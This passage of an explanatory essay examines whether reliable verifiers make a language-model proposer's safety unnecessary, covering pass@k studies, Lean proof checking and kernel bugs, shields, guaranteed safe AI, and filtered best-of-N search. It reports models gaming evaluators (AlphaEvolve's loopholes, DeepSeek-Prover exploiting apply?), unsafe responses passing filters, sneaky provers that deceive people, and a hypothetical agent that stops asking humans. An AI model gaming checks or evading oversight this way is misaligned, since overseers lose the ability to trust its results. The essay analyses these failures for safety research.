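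A model can guess the right answer if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They also found that the base model gave a reasonable probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

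Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite view in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that the pattern arises where the base model has already had a lot of relevant training, and that longer reinforcement learning can find new solutions elsewhere. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, including four of the ProRL researchers, compared the released ProRL models with their base model question by question. The table shows the results for three kinds of puzzle.

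| Puzzle | One attempt: base, ProRL | Many attempts: base, ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Dice | 0%, 18% | 100%, 100% (8,192 attempts) |
| Counting legs | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024 attempts) |

On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed. Across all the tests, its second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. So ProRL extended the base model's reach in some places but lost more than it gained overall.

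Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how such losses can hide real gains. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one is right, the model's chance of success is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, but it narrows the model's range of answers. In their main run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

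They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no correct answers to reward, this training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model seldom gives. Penalising a proposer's usual plans could similarly make it more likely to propose unusual plans that nobody has examined.

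Other results are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points but cut its success within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where models wrote specifications for programs, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model failed in 256 attempts, and the reverse happened only once. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt success kept climbing.

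Differences in the starting model and the reward may explain much of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, and its success rate rose whether it had 1 attempt per problem or 32. According to the paper, reinforcement learning usually has little left to discover because models have already seen worked solutions to the same problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward on tasks it never solved, because every attempt earned the same reward. Training it first with a more informative reward, which gave credit for partial progress, got it started. After the researchers switched to the pass-or-fail reward, success stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps before the model suddenly found the key strategy. Rewarding partial progress helps for the same reason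 that scoring partial plans helps a step-by-step search.

### Why no number of samples proves a zero

Since a language model normally gives every response some probability, "out of reach" can only mean too rare to find. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 0.037%. After 256 straight failures, the limit is about 1.2%. Some of the problems that seemed to become solvable in Chen and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been solvable on rare attempts from the start.

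Small samples are even less informative. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16, but the dice puzzles show that a model can produce much more in 8,192 attempts than in 16. Cutting off long answers can also make a solution seem missing, so *POPE* (2026) allowed each answer up to 32,000 tokens before classifying a problem as hard.

An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how misleading a success rate of zero can be. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but had never practised combining them. On 150 test problems that required both, each model made 64 attempts per problem and failed all 9,600 times.

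Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. Two of them still never succeeded. The third, a Gemma model, went from solving none of the test problems to solving 48% of them on a single attempt. The training logs show that before reinforcement learning, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it enough correct solutions to learn from.

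After Qu showed the models 100 examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning improved all three. One of the models that had learned nothing before went from 6% to 45%. So a model that knew every step of a plan could learn the plan from a few examples or lucky successes, but not without them.

These are toy problems, but a safety test could fail in the same way. A developer might sample thousands of plans from a purchasing agent, find none that misuse credentials, and then train the agent on other tasks where a plan that does misuse them occasionally comes up and succeeds. To catch this, the developer would also have to examine the plans the agent produces during training.

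### How far training can raise a rare plan

Even training that finds nothing new can make a rare plan common. Suppose a checker either rewards a response or doesn't, and training maximises reward with a KL penalty for departing from the base model. Wu and colleagues show that if rewarded responses start with a total probability of c, the ideal result gives them

e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

where β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If the checker rewards only plans that misuse credentials, and these start at one in 10,000, training raises them to 1.5% when β = 5 and to 69% when β = 10. If they start at one in a million, β = 10 raises them to 2.2%. If they start at zero, they stay there.

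The formula describes ideal training, which takes account of every possible response. In real training, the agent learns directly only from the responses it samples, so a sufficiently rare plan may never be rewarded. The base model's prior then limits what the agent can learn. But this limit weakens when the training run samples more responses or rewards partial progress, and developers who want more capable models have good reason to do both.

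On current evidence, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward mostly changes the probabilities of plans the base model already proposes. It moves further beyond those plans when developers add partial rewards, supply examples or concentrate on unsolved problems. Distillation can move further still, so a developer who filters out dangerous text and then trains on a stronger model's answers might restore the dangerous knowledge. A low prior on dangerous plans is therefore better protection in a model that will not be trained further than in one that will.

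### Do trained habits survive later training?

Developers can also try to give the proposer good habits before reinforcement learning begins. Qu cites two studies from 2025 that suggest such habits can last. Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of text in pretraining and found that reinforcement learning mainly amplified patterns the models had learned from that text. Gandhi and colleagues looked at four habits: checking work, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models without these habits improved less under the same reinforcement learning, but they improved much more when they first had extra pretraining on text rich in such reasoning.

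All four habits help a model solve problems, so reinforcement learning rewards them, but it may not reward caution in the same way. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model never to game an evaluation, but it learned to do so once gaming earned rewards. Training on unrelated articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, even without a reward working against it.

Filtering harmful text out of pretraining doesn't seem to produce good behaviour reliably either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects tendencies differently from facts because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Some exposure to bad behaviour may also help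 a model learn what to refuse.

Suppose pretraining has taught the purchasing agent to ask a person before it uses an unfamiliar account, and each question delays the order by a day. The agent's evaluator subtracts 100 points for each day of delay, so reinforcement learning on that score would gradually train the agent to stop asking. The habit would last only if the evaluator also added more than 100 points for asking.

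## Does a reliable verifier make the proposer's safety unnecessary?

If a verifier never accepted a harmful plan, it would hardly matter how many harmful plans the proposer generated. Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to this ideal, but even there people have to state the right theorem and the checker has to be free of exploitable bugs. Few plans for acting in the world can be checked against such an exact criterion. If the verifier accepts some harmful plans, the system's safety also depends on how often the proposer generates them.

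### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it took the form of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, without having to trust Alpöge or Claude. They confirmed four things:

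1. *The statement is right.* Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
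4. *The proof is valid.* Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 modules without rejecting any, and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

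These checks work the same way whether the proposer is honest, careless or hostile. Other people had already set the statement, so the proposer couldn't weaken the goal to make its task easier.

But a file containing a valid proof can still be dangerous. Lean source can contain code that runs during compilation, so the communities checked an export that could not run anything. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, describes a similar precaution. Anthropic had asked the blog's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the author compiled it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files. A proof checker therefore removes the need to trust the proposer's mathematics, but not the need to guard against other harm its output might do.

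### Bugs in the checker

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Lean's developers repaired the kernel an hour after receiving a minimal example.

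Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a million, and their mistakes are unrelated. An accidental false proof would then pass both about once in a trillion times, but a proposer able to exploit a bug in each checker could write one that passed both every time. Kumar thought the two bugs coincided by accident, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A cybersecurity AI system later found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

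A proof assistant can also report success when its kernel hasn't confirmed the proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made Lean show check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfectly sound checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it came with. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No valid proof of that version exists, so the mistake would at least delay the work. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a proof may be easy to find and look like a success.

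This happened with Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that nobody had noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the statement before everyone got excited.

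Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automated tests on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. For 398 of their findings, a machine-checkable certificate showed that the statement was defective, for example because it was impossible to prove or trivially true. One combinatorics problem had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could solve it without doing any combinatorics.

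Checking a statement can be a large job. The Xena blog estimates that a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. An AI system wrote them, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

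A written explanation can also differ from the verified proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate an incorrect proof of a true theorem about a cubic polynomial into Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without flagging it, so the Lean code compiled although the written argument was invalid. They also found places where OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, makes stronger intermediate claims than the Lean version proves. The verified theorem is still correct, but the Lean code doesn't certify the written argument.

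A purchasing agent could create the same problem by attaching a reassuring summary to its plan. If the verifier checks only the plan and a manager reads only the summary, nobody checks whether the summary matches the plan.

### AlphaEvolve's scoring loopholes

Many mathematical searches use a score, because a pass-or-fail result gives little guidance while a solution is still far off. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model edits computer programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better programs become the starting points for further edits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved several, but it also exploited loopholes in the evaluators, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

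Some loopholes came from checking a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) equals zero at every test point and is negative everywhere else, so it passes. Hardly anyone would write this function by chance, but a search that rewards negative values may be steered towards it. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

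Closing such loopholes takes work. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, reports that the researchers spent most of their time revising the evaluator and related design choices until these matched the mathematical goal. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes added a separate final check. For one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another AI system wrote a proof that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean. A flawed score could still have wasted search time, but it couldn't have made a false result pass the final check.

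### Language models with external critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) applies this division of labour to planning. A language model suggests a plan and external critics examine it. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. As in Requena and colleagues' theorem prover, the model tries again with the objections in its prompt until a plan satisfies all the critics or the budget runs out.

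If the critics are sound, every plan that leaves the loop meets the formal requirements, however unreliable the model is, but the design doesn't guarantee that any plan will pass. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied it to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on difficult tasks that included stacking blocks, colouring graphs and planning trips. The verifiers improved overall performance and guaranteed that accepted answers met the requirements, but the paper notes that such systems are "limited by how good the generator is". In some domains, a smaller and cheaper model in a loop with a verifier did as well as or better than a reasoning model.

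One argument for external critics was that language models were bad at checking their own plans. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that self-criticism could make results worse than the first attempt. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in that finding. The case for a sound external check is more durable because it doesn't depend on how capable the proposer is.

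However, the proposer and the verifier are not fully separate. Kambhampati and colleagues also use the language model to help people fill in incomplete specifications and to help experts build the domain models that some critics rely on. A mistake in that work affects both the proposals and the test. If the purchasing agent helps write the rule for which accounts are authorised, someone else has to check the rule before anyone can rely on it for protection from the agent.

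### Shields

A *shield* checks individual actions while a system is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment that specifies which situations can follow each action. A program uses the rule and the model to find the situations in which the system can still obey the rule whatever happens next, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of them.

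Looking ahead in this way matters because an allowed action can still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend at most $10,000 a month and must pay a fixed $3,000 bill at the end of the month. An $8,000 order is within the limit but leaves only $2,000 for the bill. A shield that accounts for the bill would block the order, while a simple spending check would allow it and detect the problem only when the bill arrived.

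The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it can protect against a badly trained or even hostile proposer. In most of the paper's experiments it also improved learning. The shield is in effect a hard restriction on the proposer that a program derives from a specification. Its main weakness is that somebody has to supply a model of when each action is unsafe. The paper argues that such a model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation. A spending limit is easy to model, but it is hard to model whether a supplier will use forced labour to fill an order.

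### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues extend this approach to AI systems in general. Their design has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which describes the effects that people will accept
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

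The guarantee may be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. Where the world model is uncertain, it should, if possible, include more outcomes than can really occur. For example, if deliveries normally take up to five days, the model might allow for ten.

Alpöge's proof needed no world model, because its validity depends only on the proof and the rules of logic. The safety of a plan depends on what happens when someone carries it out. For any particular plan,

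probability of harm ≤ probability that the plan breaks the specification in the model + probability that the world does something the model excludes

as long as the specification itself covers the harm. If the verifier proves that the first probability is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important, the guarantee for the real world is only about 1%. A strong search can also raise the second probability by favouring plans that exploit gaps in the model, as it did with the faulty simulator in Khattar and colleagues' robot study.

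The specification is also hard to write. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. Its developers had to revise the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended, even though a kernel is far simpler than a company or a city.

Guaranteed safe AI is still mostly a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed it among the field's priorities but noted that suitable world models are hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models and update them when their predictions are wrong. It cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error, which would let a verifier allow for that error. But the verifier would then rely on a model the agent learned,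 so how well the agent learns matters again.

### How ranking finds a filter's mistakes

Developers of language models often have no exact specification and use a learned filter instead. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a version of best-of-N that discards the responses the filter classifies as unsafe, then returns the highest-scoring response that remains. The paper defines *safety hacking* as returning an unsafe response that has passed the filter.

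Their toy example has three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Share of draws | Filter's decision | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Accept | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, but missed by the filter | 1% | Accept | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Correctly rejected | 60% | Reject | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. The ranking caused the change. The filter was no worse with more draws, and choosing at random among the accepted responses kept the unsafe share near its original level. Among 8,192 draws, about 3,200 responses are safe, and the highest-scoring one typically scores about 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe responses pass the filter, but their scores vary so much that the highest is typically about 2.6.

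Wachi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the simplest case, each draw has probability p of producing an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every possible safe one. After N draws, the system returns an unsafe response with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of drawing at least one such response. If p is 1%, this bound is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. A heavier upper tail of scores among unsafe responses is enough to cause the same problem, as with the wrong answers that Yano and colleagues studied.

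A low average error doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which one response in a million is unsafe but passes the filter, even though the filter's root-mean-square error is at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward model ranks that response first, picking the highest-ranked of three million draws will return it about 95% of the time. A developer who tested the filter on typical responses would probably consider it excellent.

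### The test on language models

The researchers then tested the effect with 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, generated 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model, either Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then labelled the selected responses as safe or unsafe.

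| Share of selected responses judged unsafe | Ranked by Beaver | Ranked by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| N = 256, no safe response had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| N = 256, an unsafe response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows add up to the figure for N = 256, apart from rounding. With more draws, the system was more likely to have at least one safe response, so fewer failures came from having no safe choice. But Beaver also ranked unsafe responses first more often, which more than cancelled this benefit. Another language model that judged both safety and quality also rated Beaver's choices lower as N rose. Skywork had the same responses and the same filter, and more search made its choices safer.

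The effect in real models was therefore much smaller than in the toy example, and it depended on the reward model. A different filter, ShieldGemma, gave a smaller rise with the same explanation. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so the figures measure disagreement between two automated judges, not confirmed harm. The comparison still shows that developers can't judge a filter's safety without knowing what ranks the responses that pass it.

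### A limit that holds for any number of candidates

More search does less damage if the system stays close to the *filtered prior*, the distribution of the proposer's responses that pass the filter. Let κ be the unsafe share of that distribution, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the system's final choices from it. Wachi and colleagues prove that

unsafe share of final choices ≤ κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ))

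The formula does not depend on N, the number of responses the system draws. If κ is 1% and χ² is at most 1, no more than about 11% of the choices can be unsafe. To keep χ² low, the researchers cap extreme reward scores and then choose at random, giving more probability to higher-scoring responses. This limited the damage in the toy example and kept the results with Beaver closer to those of a random choice among accepted responses.

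With Skywork, however, 8.7% of this cautious method's choices at N = 256 were unsafe, compared with 6.8% when taking the top score. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, so limiting its influence led to more unsafe choices. The method protects against a bad reward model but loses some of the benefit of a good one, and it can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has already accepted.

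The formula also shows why the proposer's safety still matters. Suppose 10% of the proposer's responses are unsafe, and the filter accepts every safe response and 1% of the unsafe ones. Then κ is about 0.11%, and with χ² = 1 the limit is about 3.4%. If training makes unsafe responses a hundred times rarer, κ falls to about 0.001% and the limit to about 0.3%. The proposer's safety stops affecting the limit only if the filter accepts no unsafe responses.

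These results assume that the system draws its responses independently and filters them once. Wachi and colleagues suspect that tree search and agents that revise their plans could exploit a filter more strongly, because earlier scores guide later proposals, but they didn't test this.

### Training the proposer and verifier together

A filter's error rate also changes when training teaches the proposer what the filter accepts. This may have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover that writes proofs in Lean. Lean's `apply?` command searches the library for a useful lemma while a person is writing a proof. In older versions of Lean, a proof could use it to leave a step unproved and still appear to succeed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught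 the smaller version of the model to exploit the command, which could help explain why it beat a version almost a hundred times larger on some problems.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) exposed the trick with a stricter check, using Lean to list the axioms behind a compiled proof. The list included the placeholder for an unproved step. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using such checks in the training reward as well as in the final test, because a strict final test can only reveal that training has already gone wrong.

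Developers can also keep training the verifier as the proposer changes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with language models that solved school mathematics problems. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
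3. Train a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts.

The next verifier can learn from the sneaky prover's successes. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People with limited time, who had not taken part in the training, also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training had also produced a proposer that was better at deceiving people.

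So this kind of training makes the proposer's aims more important when people do the final check. The training also depends on knowing which solutions are correct. That is easy in school mathematics but hard for a business plan or a new drug. And a verifier learns only from the tricks its sneaky prover discovers, so a more capable proposer might find others.

### When the verifier rejects everything

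Wachi and colleagues' system returns nothing if no response passes the filter. Returning nothing is often the safest choice, but people who want a result may be tempted to lower the threshold or keep searching until something passes.

Searching until a plan passes works if the verifier is exact, but with an imperfect verifier it can be worse than giving up. Suppose one plan in a million is good, and the verifier accepts every good plan but also wrongly accepts one bad plan in 10,000. The system will stop after about 10,000 plans on average, and the accepted plan will have a 99% chance of being bad. If the task is impossible, every accepted plan is bad. A better proposer raises the share of good plans among those that pass, which a longer search can't do. Setting a limit on the number of plans also helps, because the system can then stop and report failure.

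Repeated rejection can also mean that the specification is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics in Lean, describes three false statements whose errors an AI system had missed in several reviews. The system kept failing to prove them and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites of the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. The project recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the proof keeps failing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also traced some failures to faulty statements. Two provers solved none of 20 defective benchmark problems, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two.

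When the verifier rejects every proposal, a theorem prover can wait while someone investigates, and a purchasing agent can usually ask a manager and deliver a day late. A car at full speed can't return no answer, because continuing without a decision is also an action. A shield for such a system has to reject any action that might leave the system with no safe next step, so its designers must decide in advance what the system can safely do when every proposal fails.
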